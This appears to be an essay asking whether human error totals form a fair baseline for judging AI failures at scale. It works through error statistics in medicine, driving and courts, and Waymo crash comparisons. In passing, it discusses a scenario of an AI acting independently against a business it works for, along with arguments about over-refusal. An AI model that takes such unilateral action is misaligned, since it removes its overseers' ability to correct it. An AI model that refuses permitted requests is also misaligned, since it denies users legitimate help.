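# Human error at the scale of AI: is the human total a fair baseline?

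## What is the volume argument about AI, and what does a human baseline mean?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now answer questions, write software, read medical scans and drive cars for very large numbers of people. The volume argument is that even a very low failure rate is unacceptable in such a system, because it makes so many decisions that rare failures add up to a large total. Critics of AI use this to argue for holding machines to a stricter standard than people. But people also make billions of consequential decisions a day, and their errors in medicine, on the roads and in the courts add up as well. Judging whether machines deserve the stricter standard therefore requires a human baseline, which is the number of errors people would have made in the machines' place.

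Written out, the argument has four steps:

1. An AI system makes a very large number of decisions, say one billion a day.
2. It fails at some very low rate, say once per million decisions.
3. That makes 1,000 failures a day, or 365,000 a year.
4. So many failures are unacceptable, so a failure rate that would be fine in a person is too high for the system.

The multiplication is correct. The weak point is step 4, which sets the whole output of a system beside the conduct of one person. Suppose a person makes 100 decisions of the relevant kind each day and also fails once per million. She can expect one failure every 10,000 days, or about 27 years, and her colleagues will think her nearly faultless. But it takes ten million people like her to make one billion decisions a day, and between them they fail 1,000 times a day too. Hardly anyone notices, because about 96 in 100 of them get through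 any given year without a single failure. (Call this reply the parity argument: if the volume argument is sound, it counts against humanity as much as against AI.)

### Expected harm

The quantity at issue is a product of three factors:

$$\text{expected harm} = \text{decisions} \times \text{error rate} \times \text{harm per error}$$

If an average failure costs $200, the system above does $200,000 of harm a day, and so do the ten million people combined. If the system failed half as often but each of its failures cost three times as much, it would do one and a half times as much harm as the people. When the number of decisions is equal, expected harm can differ only if the error rate or the harm per error differs.

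The product leaves out two more ways machines could differ from people. The first is how errors cluster. If a billion decisions a day fail independently, the daily count stays close to 1,000 and usually falls within about 30 of it. If a single fault causes all the failures, there might be 364 days with no failures and then 365,000 on the last day of the year. The yearly total is the same, but the harm per error goes up if hospitals, courts or banks can't cope with a year's failures in a day. The second is who answers for the error. Two patients can suffer the same injury, and one can sue a surgeon while the other can't find anybody to hold responsible.

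Holding the number of decisions equal is a simplification, because people ask for more decisions when each one costs less. A tenant who would never have paid a lawyer may ask a chatbot to check a lease. Some of those extra answers will be wrong and many will be useful, so counting only the wrong ones can't tell us whether the tenant should have asked.

### Errors, exposure and the baseline

Here, an error is a decision or action that falls short of its aim, or of the standard for the task, without any intent to harm. Wrongdoing is harm that someone intends or knowingly accepts. A pharmacist makes an error by misreading a dose, but does wrong by diluting the drug and selling the remainder. Statistics often mix the two. For example, some road deaths follow from inattention and some from a decision to drive drunk. A baseline that includes both makes people look more error-prone than they are.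 An error is also different from a bad outcome, because sound decisions sometimes turn out badly and careless ones often do no damage.

Exposure is the number of chances for an error, measured in units such as decisions, miles, patient visits or trials. The error rate is failures divided by exposure, and the choice of unit can change how drivers or systems rank. Two drivers who each crash once a year have the same yearly crash rate, but if one drives 20,000 miles a year and the other 5,000, the second crashes four times as often per mile.

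The human baseline is the harm people cause when they make the same kind of decision the same number of times under the same conditions. Comparisons can go wrong on any of these. If a hospital gives its software the routine scans and sends the difficult ones to a radiologist, the raw error rates will make the software look better than it is. Testing doctors in a quiet room with plenty of time will overstate how well they do at work. The people in the baseline should be those who would otherwise do the work, with their usual skill and tiredness. For the tenant with the lease, that may well mean the tenant working without help.

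### How developers reason about volume

One version of the volume argument needs no comparison with people. It concerns language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, point out that developers test a model on hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. If query *i* has probability $p_i$ of producing some bad output, the chance of at least one bad output in *n* queries is

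$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n}(1 - p_i)$$

If every query had a one-in-a-million chance of causing a failure, a test of 1,000 queries would have a 0.1% chance of revealing one. Over a million queries the chance would be 63%, and over a billion a failure would be almost certain. Real queries vary widely, and a few account for much of the risk, so Jones and colleagues use the worst queries in a small test to forecast failures in a large deployment. This is a good reason to expect failures that no test revealed, but it isn't evidence that people would do better. Drivers are also tested briefly, for about an hour at most, before getting a licence that covers decades.

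Anthropic has made the volume argument about its own product, Claude. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude for exchanges that risked giving users a distorted picture of reality, leading them to value judgments that were not authentically theirs, or prompting them to act against their own values. Severe cases occurred in roughly one in 1,000 to one in 10,000 conversations, depending on the domain. Anthropic commented that "even a very low rate affects a substantial number of people". That is true, but a comparison with humans would also require the rate at which friends, relatives and paid advisers leave people in the same state.

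Anthropic also considers scale in *Claude's Constitution*, a document that describes the values and conduct it wants from Claude and that it uses in training. Many people with different intentions send Claude the same message, so Anthropic regards Claude's decisions about how to respond as "more like policies than individual choices". It suggests imagining that 1,000 users ask which household chemicals make a dangerous gas when combined. Most are curious or want to stay safe, and the information is easy to find, so Anthropic concludes that Claude can probably answer. A request for detailed instructions for making such a gas calls for more hesitation. Some tasks are so dangerous that Claude should refuse them even if only one user in 1,000, or one in a million, could use them to hurt others. Other tasks are fine even if most of the people asking want to do harm, because the possible harm is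 small or the benefit to everyone else is large.

The one-in-a-million case looks like the volume argument, but the number of users does no work in it. Suppose a fraction *q* of the people who send a message will misuse the answer, each doing harm *h*, and every other sender gets a benefit *b*. Answering all *N* of them is worth

$$N \times [(1-q)\,b - q\,h]$$

*N* multiplies the good and the harm equally, so it cannot change which is larger. With *q* at one in a million, refusal makes sense only if one misuse does about a million times as much harm as one honest use does good. Help with a mass-casualty weapon could meet that condition, but advice on which household cleaners not to mix could not. A human expert who received the dangerous request only once, with the same odds of misuse, should also refuse it. Refusing has downsides too, and Anthropic tells Claude never to treat an unhelpful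 answer as automatically safe. The one in a million is the share of users with bad intentions, not an error rate that Anthropic sets for the model.

Scale matters differently elsewhere in the constitution, where Anthropic considers a case in which Claude, in the middle of a task, finds evidence that the business it is working for is running a huge fraud. Anthropic wants Claude to be cautious before acting independently, partly because its errors can "compound or be duplicated across conversations" and may be harder to correct than one employee's. It has a similar worry about opinions, since a model that nudges a great many users towards its own views could affect society more than one person doing the same. These concerns are about clustering and the reach of one system's influence. They don't follow from the size of the total, and the parity argument does not address them.

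### How many decisions AI systems make

One billion decisions a day is a round number for illustration. The public evidence on the real figure consists mostly of user counts. According to the investor-research site Sacra, Adam Fry of OpenAI said on 2 November 2026 that ChatGPT had reached 1.2 billion weekly active users. Message counts are older and don't quite agree. Samaa TV reported OpenAI's statement that users were sending more than three billion messages a day in 2025, when ChatGPT was nearing 700 million weekly users. Superlines' *Essential ChatGPT Statistics for 2026*, a vendor's compilation, still gives 2.5 billion a day as the latest official figure. If people write as often now as they did then, they now send somewhere between four and five billion messages a day.

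A message is not a decision, though, and the best evidence on the difference comes from outside researchers. Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, studied 249,834 conversations sampled at random from the Claude.ai website between 25 April and 9 May 2026. The Stanford team wrote the questions, a Claude model answered them for every conversation, and the team saw only the aggregated results. One question concerned the stakes of the task. About 34% of conversations had no task to assess, being casual chat or plain questions and answers. The rest divided as follows:

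| Tier | Share of conversations with a task | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ephemeral | 20% | personal notes |
| Operational | 24% | a presentation draft for one's own team |
| Consequential | 44% | a client email that needs careful wording |
| High stakes | 12% | a regulatory filing, or a contract with legal liability |

Of the conversations that had a task, 56% were consequential or higher, or about 37% of all conversations. Anthropic's (2026) announcement of the results said that "over half of Claude conversations" involved consequential tasks, leaving out the restriction to conversations with a task. About 8% of all conversations involved high-stakes work, and a separate yes-or-no question in the same study gave nearly the same share. The bar for "consequential" is fairly low, as the client email shows.

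These figures deserve moderate trust. To check the model's labels, Shao and colleagues labeled ten public chatbot conversations by hand for each question. The model's labels matched theirs 56% of the time at first, and they reworded the questions until all the labels matched. This is a much weaker test than checking the labels on new conversations. The sample also leaves out coding agents, business accounts and companies that build Claude into their own software, which may account for much of the most consequential use.

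Even a consequential conversation is seldom one decision by the AI. Conversations averaged 6.5 turns on ephemeral tasks and 12.4 on high-stakes ones, and the person usually makes the final choice. Shao and colleagues found that the human led and the AI assisted in 72% of conversations, while the AI worked largely or wholly on its own in 18%. Users took the output without changes in 21% of ephemeral tasks and 13% of high-stakes ones.

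For coding agents, which write and run software for a user, counting messages instead understates the number of decisions. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with one such agent, Claude Code. People typically made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it, so one short instruction can lead to many decisions by Claude. A bank's fraud filter makes decisions all day without exchanging any messages.

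A crude estimate is still possible for chatbots. If ChatGPT handles four and a half billion messages a day, with nine messages to a conversation, and the 37% share from Claude applies, it has a little under 200 million consequential conversations a day. That could easily be wrong by a factor of three, partly because ChatGPT's users may bring it lighter work than Claude's do. Elfsight, another vendor, estimates that 73% of consumer ChatGPT use is outside work.

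The other number in the illustration, one failure per million, is far too low for chatbots if "failure" means any error at all. Shao and colleagues found some friction (anything that slowed the user down) in about half of all conversations, and traced 8.3% of those cases to the model making things up. That is about one conversation in 25, not counting inventions that nobody noticed. Anthropic, in its *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), advises against treating open-ended categories like these as precise measurements, but no plausible correction would bring one in 25 close to one in a million. Most such errors probably do little damage, since users took active steps to recover in 79% of the conversations with friction. A rate of one in a million makes sense only for failures that get past the user and do serious harm, and nobody can work out that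 rate from a count of messages.

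## How much harm do human errors in medicine, driving and the courts add up to?

Estimates of deaths from errors in US hospitals range from about 22,000 to about 251,000 a year. Road crashes kill about 1.19 million people a year worldwide, and at least 4.1% of people sentenced to death in the United States are innocent, according to the best study of those sentences. A human baseline requires dividing totals like these by exposure, which in many cases nobody has counted.

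### Deaths from hospital care

The US has no official count of deaths from medical error. Makary and Daniel (2016) point out in *Medical error* that US death certificates record causes by disease code, and most mistakes have no code. Researchers therefore have to estimate the number. Their estimates are much higher when they start with everyone admitted to hospital, look for injuries from care and count the deaths that followed than when they start with patients who died and ask whether better care would have saved them.

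The best-known estimate, 44,000 to 98,000 deaths a year, starts with admissions. It comes from the Institute of Medicine's *To Err is Human* (2000), the work of a US advisory body that first released it in 1999. The committee collected no new data. It took two earlier reviews of hospital records, covering more than 30,000 discharges in New York in 1984 and 15,000 in Colorado and Utah in 1992, and applied their rates to the 33.6 million US admissions of 1997. In New York, 3.7% of patients had an adverse event, which is an injury from care rather than from the illness. Reviewers judged 58% of these events preventable, and 13.6% of them ended in death:

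$$33.6\text{ million} \times 0.037 \times 0.58 \times 0.136 \approx 98{,}000$$

The corresponding rates in Colorado and Utah were 2.9%, 53% and 6.6%. Most of the gap between the two estimates comes from the share of injuries that ended in death, which was twice as high in New York. But multiplying the Colorado and Utah rates in the same way gives about 34,000 deaths, not 44,000. About 8.5% of the preventable injuries would have to be fatal to reach 44,000.

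Sox and Woloshin (2000), in *How many deaths are due to medical error?*, went back to the original studies and could not confirm either end of the range. The studies supported the finding that about 3 or 4% of patients suffered an injury, but they had not defined a preventable adverse event or formally checked how reliably reviewers judged preventability. Sox and Woloshin described the methods behind the 98,000 figure as highly subjective and those behind the 44,000 figure as unknown. The Institute of Medicine, however, noted that reviewers could find only the errors that somebody had written down, which would make its range too low.

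Makary and Daniel's figure of 251,454 deaths a year is also calculated from admissions. They took four reports published after *To Err is Human*, worked out the share of admissions in each that ended in a preventable death from care, and averaged the four shares (0.71%, 0.62%, 1.13% and 0.38%) to get 0.71%. They then multiplied that by the 35.4 million US admissions in 2013. The resulting total would make medical error the third most common cause of death in the country.

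Three of the four reports reviewed patient records, covering 3,974 patients and 35 deaths in total. The fourth came from HealthGrades, a company that sells hospital ratings. It estimated deaths by combining the frequency of certain complications, such as pressure ulcers and bloodstream infections, with an assumed death rate for each. Makary and Daniel gave all four equal weight. They also counted all nine deaths in one of the record reviews as preventable, although that review had not separated preventable injuries from the rest.

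The main criticism, made by Shojania and Dixon-Woods (2016) in *Estimating deaths due to medical error*, is that the record reviews were designed to measure injuries, not deaths, and had no stated method for deciding whether an injury had killed the patient. In their example, doctors give a man in intensive care with failing organs an antibiotic they should have known he was allergic to. He gets a rash, they change the drug, and a week later he dies of organ failure. The injury was preventable, but it probably didn't kill him. The HealthGrades method has a similar flaw, since the patients who get hospital infections are often the ones who were already most likely to die. In one analysis, patients who caught the gut infection *Clostridium difficile* had started with an 8.0% risk of death, compared with 1.8% for the others.

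Shojania and Dixon-Woods also object to how the estimate was scaled up. Two of the four reports covered only patients on Medicare, the public insurance scheme that mostly serves people over 65, yet Makary and Daniel applied the average to every admission in the country, about a tenth of which are for births. About 700,000 people die in US hospitals each year, so 251,454 deaths from error would be more than a third of the total, which most doctors would find hard to reconcile with what they see at work. Makary and Daniel believe their figure is too low, because it leaves out deaths outside hospital and errors missing from the records. Those omissions are worth studying, but they don't fix the problems with the estimate for deaths in hospital.

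*Rate of Preventable Mortality in Hospitalized Patients* (Rodwin, Bilan and colleagues, 2020) pooled eight studies in which doctors had reviewed the records of 12,503 adults who died in hospital. It counted a death as preventable if the reviewers thought better care would more likely than not have prevented it. The pooled share was 3.1%, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.2% to 4.1%. Applied to about 715,000 US hospital deaths a year, that share gives 22,165 preventable deaths, and the confidence interval alone gives a range of about 16,000 to 29,000. Two studies looked separately at patients who could have expected to live more than three months, and found only 0.5% to 1.0% of deaths preventable, or at most about 7,150 a year in the US.

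Of the eight pooled studies, three came from the UK, two from Norway and one each from Denmark, the Netherlands and Canada. None was American, so the US figure assumes that American hospitals prevent deaths about as well as hospitals in those countries do. *Avoidability of hospital deaths and association with hospital-wide mortality ratios* (Hogan, Zipfel and colleagues, 2015), the largest of the British studies, covered 34 English hospital trusts and put the share of deaths that were avoidable at 3.6%.

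Doctors also disagree about which deaths were preventable. Agreement between reviewers is often measured by kappa, which is 0 when they agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. In the three pooled studies that reported kappa, it was between 0.40 and 0.49. The 50% cut-off also makes the count inaccurate. If 100 patients each had a 20% chance of surviving with better care, about 20 of them died because they didn't get it, but a reviewer who judged every case perfectly would count none. The cut-off overcounts deaths that were probably, but not certainly, preventable, and nobody knows how far the two errors offset each other.

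For deaths inside hospitals, Rodwin and colleagues' lower estimate is still more believable than Makary and Daniel's, because it rests on thousands of deaths rather than a few dozen and its reviewers judged whether the patient would have lived without the error. Rodwin and colleagues' figure is about one preventable death per 1,600 admissions, against one per 141 for Makary and Daniel's. Earlier estimates also varied widely. Kobewka, van Walraven and colleagues (2017), in *The prevalence of potentially preventable deaths in an acute care hospital*, found published estimates of the preventable share of hospital deaths ranging from 6% to 27%.

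### Missed diagnoses

*Burden of serious harms from diagnostic error in the USA* (Newman-Toker, Nassery and colleagues, 2023) gives a much larger figure of 795,000 Americans killed or permanently disabled each year. It counts only harm from missed or late diagnoses, but it includes disability as well as death, and covers clinics and emergency departments as well as hospital wards. Newman-Toker and colleagues calculate the harm disease by disease. For example, about 952,000 Americans have a stroke each year, and studies suggest that doctors initially miss 17.5% of strokes, or about 166,000. The paper estimates that 9.8% of all stroke patients, or about 94,000 people, die or are permanently disabled in connection with a missed diagnosis.

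They did the same for 14 other diseases, including sepsis, pneumonia and lung cancer, and used average error rates for the remaining vascular diseases, infections and cancers. These three groups came to 13.7 million cases a year, 1.51 million missed diagnoses and 603,000 serious harms. Earlier research had put the three groups' share of all serious harm from misdiagnosis at 75.8%, so they divided:

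$$\frac{603{,}000}{0.758} \approx 795{,}000$$

In other studies, about 46.7% of serious harms were deaths. Applying that share to the total of 795,000 gives 371,000 deaths and 424,000 disabilities. The total could plausibly be anywhere from 598,000 to just over a million.

The weakest part of the estimate is the rate of serious harm per error. *How safe is the diagnostic process in healthcare?*, an editorial in the same journal (Marang-van de Mheen, Thomas and Graber, 2023), traced this rate to five studies with 374 serious harms among 1,216 diagnostic errors, or 30.8%. Every disease's harm rate uses that percentage, adjusted for the disease's severity. Two of the five studies were surveys that asked doctors to recall an error, and people tend to remember the worst ones. Two others selected records with warning signs of harm. The fifth used voluntary incident reports, which probably lowered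 the percentage. A recent review of hospital inpatients, *Incidence, contributing factors, and predictors of diagnostic errors in medical inpatients*, found major harm in a smaller share, five of the 52 patients with a diagnostic error, though five is very few and the review's definition of major harm may differ.

Marang-van de Mheen and colleagues have two more objections. The reviewers in the underlying studies often judged only that an error had contributed to a harm, so it goes too far to say that misdiagnosis caused all of the harm. The main calculation also includes diseases that hospitals recorded as a patient's secondary diagnosis, where missing the diagnosis is probably less harmful. Leaving these out lowers the total to 549,000, which they consider closer to the truth. They accept that the problem is very large either way.

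The estimate is also hard to reconcile with the reviews of hospital deaths. Newman-Toker and colleagues' method implies about 105,000 inpatient deaths a year from misdiagnosis alone, nearly five times what Rodwin and colleagues found for all kinds of error. Some of the gap comes from definitions, since a missed diagnosis can precede a death that prompt treatment would not have prevented. Newman-Toker and colleagues acknowledge that the number of preventable cases is uncertain. Their total is best read as an estimate of how many people suffer serious harm after a missed diagnosis, and the number a correct diagnosis would have saved must be smaller.

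Their paper also shows how much the rate of harm depends on whether it is measured per visit or per case of disease. Americans make over a billion healthcare visits a year, so 795,000 serious harms is about one in every 1,260 visits. But most visits don't involve a dangerous disease. Among patients who have one from the three main groups, doctors miss or delay the diagnosis in 11.1% of cases, and 4.4% of the patients, or one in 23, suffer serious harm. The rate for emergency departments is in between. *Framing diagnostic error* cites an estimate that 5.7% of US emergency visits involve a diagnostic error and 0.3% of patients suffer serious harm. The rate per case is the right baseline for software that looks for strokes, although a person with a sore throat should care about the rate per visit.

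No comparable world total exists. Newman-Toker and colleagues roughly estimate seven million serious harms a year in the rich countries of the OECD. They applied the American rate per visit to 1.3 billion people who average 6.5 doctor's appointments a year. In poorer countries, both the errors and the visits are largely uncounted.

### Driving

Road deaths are much easier to count. The World Health Organization, in its *Global status report on road safety 2023*, estimated 1.19 million in 2021, or about 15 for every 100,000 people. Nobody has a reliable count of the miles people drive worldwide, so a world rate per mile isn't available. In the US it is. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety agency, estimated 39,345 deaths in 2024 over about 3.28 trillion vehicle miles:

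$$\frac{39{,}345}{3.28\text{ trillion}} \approx 1.20 \text{ deaths per 100 million miles}$$

That is one death for every 83 million miles. A person who drives 12,000 miles a year would take almost 7,000 years to cover that distance. Less serious crashes are far more common. The US has about six million police-reported crashes a year, or roughly one for every half a million miles. Many small collisions go unreported, so the true rate is higher by an unknown amount.

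These figures are counts of deaths and crashes, not errors, though a popular statistic makes the two seem nearly the same. *A Comprehensive Review of Human Error in Risk-Informed Decision Making* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) repeats the statistic that NHTSA attributes 94% of road crashes to driver error. Others have turned this into the claim that human error causes 94% of serious accidents.

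The 94% figure comes from an NHTSA survey of 5,470 crashes between 2005 and 2007. Investigators gave each crash a single "critical reason", the immediate reason for the event that made the crash unavoidable. This is often the last failure in a chain. They assigned it to the driver in 94% of cases, to the vehicle in 2% and to the road or weather in 2%, and could not tell in the rest. NHTSA warned in its summary that the critical reason was not meant as the cause of the crash or as an assignment of fault.

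Suppose a driver runs a stop sign hidden by an overgrown tree and hits another car. The critical reason is that she failed to see the sign, so the crash counts toward the 94%. But trimming the tree would also have prevented it, and a roundabout, better brakes on the other car or a lower speed limit might have. Since one crash can have several causes, the shares that different remedies could prevent may add up to well over 100%. A machine wouldn't necessarily avoid 94% of crashes, because the sign would be hidden from it too and it might make mistakes that people don't. Deaths or crashes per mile are the better human baseline, because they can be measured without deciding who was at fault in each crash.

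### The courts

Wrongful convictions are harder to detect than crashes, because if courts could easily tell which defendants were innocent, they wouldn't have convicted them. Researchers usually rely on exonerations, in which officials clear a convicted person after new evidence of innocence emerges. By the spring of 2025, the National Registry of Exonerations, an American research project, had recorded more than 3,600 exonerations since 1989.

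That count cannot be turned into an error rate for ordinary crimes. American courts produce roughly a million felony convictions a year, which works out to about one exoneration for every 10,000 convictions, but that ratio mostly reflects how rarely anyone re-examines a conviction. The great majority of felony convictions follow guilty pleas, which leave little trial evidence to review. A man who gets a six-month sentence for a burglary he didn't commit will usually be free before anyone could reopen the case, and few lawyers will take it on without pay. Courts also acquit guilty people, and no registry counts those cases.

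Death sentences are an exception, because lawyers and courts re-examine them for years. Gross, O'Brien and colleagues (2014) observed in *Rate of false conviction of criminal defendants who are sentenced to death* that such sentences made up less than a tenth of 1% of US prison sentences but about 12% of exonerations from 1989 to early 2012. They followed all 7,482 people sentenced to death in the US from 1973 to 2004. By the end of that period, 117 (1.6%) had been exonerated, 943 had been executed, 298 had died of other causes, and 3,449 were still on death row. The other 2,675 had left death row but remained in prison, most of them resentenced to life.

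The 1.6% is too low as an estimate of innocence. Some people had arrived on death row only recently, and exoneration usually takes many years. Others had moved to a life sentence, after which the intense scrutiny largely stops. Gross and colleagues dealt with this by survival analysis, a method that medical researchers use when patients leave a trial at different times. It works out the chance of exoneration in each period using only the people still under threat of execution, and then combines the periods:

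$$1 - \prod_{t}\left(1 - \frac{d_t}{n_t}\right)$$

Here $n_t$ is the number of people still under threat of execution at the start of period *t*, and $d_t$ is the number exonerated during it. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 people sentenced to death, 10 are exonerated in the first decade, and 490 others move to life sentences at the end of it. In the second decade, 10 of the remaining 500 are exonerated. The simple count gives 20 in 1,000, or 2%. The survival method multiplies the chances of *not* being exonerated in each decade, 99% and 98%, to get about 97%, which leaves an exoneration rate of about 3%. This rate is higher because the method doesn't treat the 490 who left as guilty.

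On the real data, the method gives 4.1% after 21 years, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.8% to 5.2%. That would mean about 307 of the 7,482 people were innocent, while only 117 had been cleared. The calculation assumes that people who left death row were as likely to be innocent as those who stayed. Gross and colleagues think they were probably more likely to be innocent, since courts and governors tend to reduce a sentence when they doubt the person's guilt. Some innocent people also never prove their innocence. For both reasons, they treat 4.1% as a conservative estimate. The estimate could also be too high, because an exonerated person can be guilty, but it would take many such cases to offset the other two effects.

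The 4.1% rate shouldn't be applied to other crimes. Capital cases are nearly all murders, where the police are under great pressure to find somebody and the victim can't testify. But the defence often gets more time and money than it would for a burglary. Nobody knows whether the rate for burglary is higher or lower.

### From totals to rates

The estimates below are relative to exposure. The hospital figures use admissions from either the late 1990s or 2013, so small differences between them mean little.

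| Harm | Total | Exposure | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| US hospital deaths from error (Institute of Medicine) | 44,000 to 98,000 a year | 33.6 million admissions | 1 in 760 to 1 in 340 |
| US hospital deaths from error (Makary and Daniel) | 251,454 a year | 35.4 million admissions | 1 in 141 |
| Preventable US hospital deaths (Rodwin and colleagues) | 22,165 a year | about 35 million admissions | 1 in 1,600 |
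| US deaths and disabilities after misdiagnosis (Newman-Toker and colleagues) | 795,000 a year | over 1 billion visits | about 1 in 1,260 |
| US road deaths, 2024 | 39,345 | 3.28 trillion miles | 1 per 83 million miles |
| World road deaths, 2021 | 1.19 million | miles unknown | 15 per 100,000 people |
| Innocent people sentenced to death in the US, 1973–2004 | about 307 | 7,482 death sentences | 1 in 24 |
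| Other wrongful US convictions | unknown | about 1 million felony convictions a year | unknown |

None of these rates is per decision, which is the unit in the volume argument. A hospital stay can involve hundreds of decisions, such as which drug to give and when to call a doctor, and a mile of city driving involves many more than a mile of empty motorway. If an average stay had 100 consequential decisions, one preventable death in 1,600 stays would mean one fatal error in 160,000 decisions. But the 100 is a made-up number, and nobody has a good estimate of the real one.

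Drug orders give the closest thing to a true error rate per decision, because each order is a recorded decision that a pharmacist can check. The Institute of Medicine cites a teaching hospital with 3.13 errors per 1,000 orders, of which 1.81 were significant. At two children's hospitals, reviewers found 479 faulty orders among 101,022, or one in 211. Of the faulty orders, 27 could have killed the child, or about one in 3,700 of all orders. Pharmacists at another hospital stopped about four prescribing errors per 1,000 orders.

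But enough errors get through to do real damage. *Preventable medication harm across health care settings* pooled 81 studies of 285,687 patients and estimated that about 3% of patients suffer preventable harm from drugs. The rate varied widely between studies and was 11% in elderly care.

These rates for drug orders are close to people's error rates on simple mental tasks in the laboratory. Raymond Panko, who studies errors in spreadsheets, has collected dozens of such experiments. As a rule of thumb, people leave an undetected error in about 0.5% of simple mechanical actions such as typing, and in about 5% of harder steps such as writing a line of computer code. The rate for five-digit multiplication is about 1.5%. Laboratory volunteers have little to lose by a mistake, so they may take less care than pharmacists, but pharmacists may be more tired because some work night shifts.

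The illustration of the volume argument assumed a person who fails once in a million decisions, but such a person would be extraordinarily careful. Ordinary people slip once in every 20 to 200 steps, even when the task is easy. They cause far less harm in total than those rates suggest because most slips do no damage, and colleagues, checklists and sometimes luck stop many of the others. The rate can also change a great deal. Anaesthesia killed about two patients in 10,000 in the early 1980s, but only about one in 200,000 to 300,000 by the time of *To Err is Human*, which is 40 to 60 times fewer. The Institute of Medicine credits better monitoring, practice guidelines and other systematic measures against error. Any human baseline therefore applies only to a particular time and way of working.

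### Error and deliberate wrong

Much of the harm that people do to each other is wrongdoing, not error. The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime's *Global Study on Homicide 2023* counted about 458,000 homicides in 2021, or 5.8 for every 100,000 people. That is more than a third of the number of road deaths in the same year, but nearly all of these killings were intentional, so they should be counted separately from errors. Nor is there a sensible way to calculate an error rate for them, because nobody could count the occasions on which one person might have killed another and did not.

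The totals for driving and the courts also include deliberate wrongs. Roughly three in ten US road deaths involve a drunk driver. Leaving those deaths out would lower the death rate from 1.20 to about 0.84 per 100 million miles, on the simplifying assumption that drunk drivers account for very few of the miles. In the courts, Gross and colleagues found in 2020 that misconduct by police, prosecutors or other officials contributed to 54% of the 2,400 exonerations they examined. A detective who hides evidence does so deliberately, but the jury that trusts him is still making a mistake.

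Whether to leave such cases out depends on the comparison. An estimate of how reliably people drive when they are trying to drive well should exclude drunk drivers, but someone deciding whether to replace human drivers with software should include them, since the software would replace them too. Homicide is different, because most killings are not failed attempts at a task that a machine might take over. If the human total includes killings, the AI total should also include the harm that people do on purpose with AI systems.

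## Do AI systems make fewer errors than people on the same tasks?

One company's driverless cars have far fewer serious crashes per mile on city streets than human drivers do. In medicine, most trials compare doctors who use AI with doctors who don't, and the measured benefit to patients has been small or too uncertain to detect. In the courts, researchers can compare an algorithm's choices with a judge's, but they often can't tell which was right.

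### Driving

Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, runs taxis with nobody at the wheel in Phoenix, Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area, Austin and Atlanta. By the end of June 2026 they had driven 271.3 million miles in those five areas without a human driver. Waymo publishes a running comparison between their crashes and the number human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places:

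| Crashes involving | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | about 58 | about 3 | 55 fewer (95%) |
| An airbag going off in any vehicle | about 437 | about 80 | 357 fewer (82%) |
| Any reported injury | about 1,024 | about 183 | 841 fewer (82%) |

Waymo's page gives the differences and the percentages, and I calculated the other numbers from them. For serious crashes, the difference is 55 and the unrounded reduction is 94.8%, so the expected number is 55 / 0.948, or about 58, and the actual number is 58 - 55, or 3.

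Three is a small count, and luck plays a large part in small counts. A standard 95% interval around it runs from 0.6 to 8.8 crashes, so the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%. (This assumes that the crashes are independent of one another, which would not hold if the whole fleet shared a fault.)

Waymo does not report deaths separately, because its cars have not driven far enough for a useful comparison. At the US average of one death per 83 million miles, human drivers would have had about three deaths over this distance. Drivers of average safety would have no deaths about one time in 26, so even a record of no deaths would be only modest evidence that Waymo's cars are safer. The national average is also a poor guide to city streets, since it includes freeways and country roads. Waymo has instead reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation, with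 its software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results come from a company's simulation of its own product, so they can't replace a count of real deaths.

The human benchmark starts with police crash records and estimates of miles driven in the counties where Waymo operates. Waymo keeps only passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways. It then adjusts for where in each county its cars drive, because dense districts have more crashes per mile. Suppose human drivers have four injury crashes per million miles downtown and one in the suburbs, and do a quarter of their driving downtown. Their average is 1.75. If Waymo does three-quarters of its driving downtown, the right benchmark is much higher:

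$$0.75 \times 4 + 0.25 \times 1 = 3.25$$

The real data also vary widely by location. The benchmark for injury crashes is 6.71 per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix.

People also fail to report many crashes to the police. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, and Waymo raises its human benchmark for those crashes to compensate. Without the correction, the benchmark would fall from 3.77 to about 2.6 crashes per million miles, and Waymo's reduction in injury crashes would fall from 82% to about 74%. Waymo doesn't correct its benchmarks for serious crashes or airbag crashes, which probably makes human drivers look a little safer than they are.

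A less obvious choice is to count crashed vehicles instead of crashes. If two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles of driving, but each of them crashed after 100. Waymo's record is like the record of one of those drivers, because it includes only the miles its own vehicles drove. The average US crash involves 1.8 vehicles, so comparing Waymo's record with the national rate of crashes per mile makes Waymo look nearly twice as dangerous as it is.

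Some differences remain after these adjustments. Crashes are more common late at night, and Waymo can't adjust for this because it has no hourly figures for human mileage. Its cars sometimes travel empty, with nobody inside to hurt, but airbags go off in empty cars too, and airbag crashes are down by the same 82%. Staff can also advise a car remotely in confusing situations, so the comparison is between human drivers and a machine with occasional human help.

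The benchmark also includes drunk and distracted drivers, but a stricter one would change the result little. About three in ten fatal crashes involve a drunk driver. If the same were true of serious crashes, excluding those crashes would lower the expected number from 58 to about 41, and Waymo would still have 93% fewer.

Waymo's advantage over human drivers is much larger in some kinds of crash than in others. At intersections, its cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles, where human drivers would have had about 404. In rear-end crashes, they had 88, where human drivers would have had about 169. Rear-end crashes now make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes. The comparison includes crashes regardless of fault, so it doesn't show how often the other driver was to blame.

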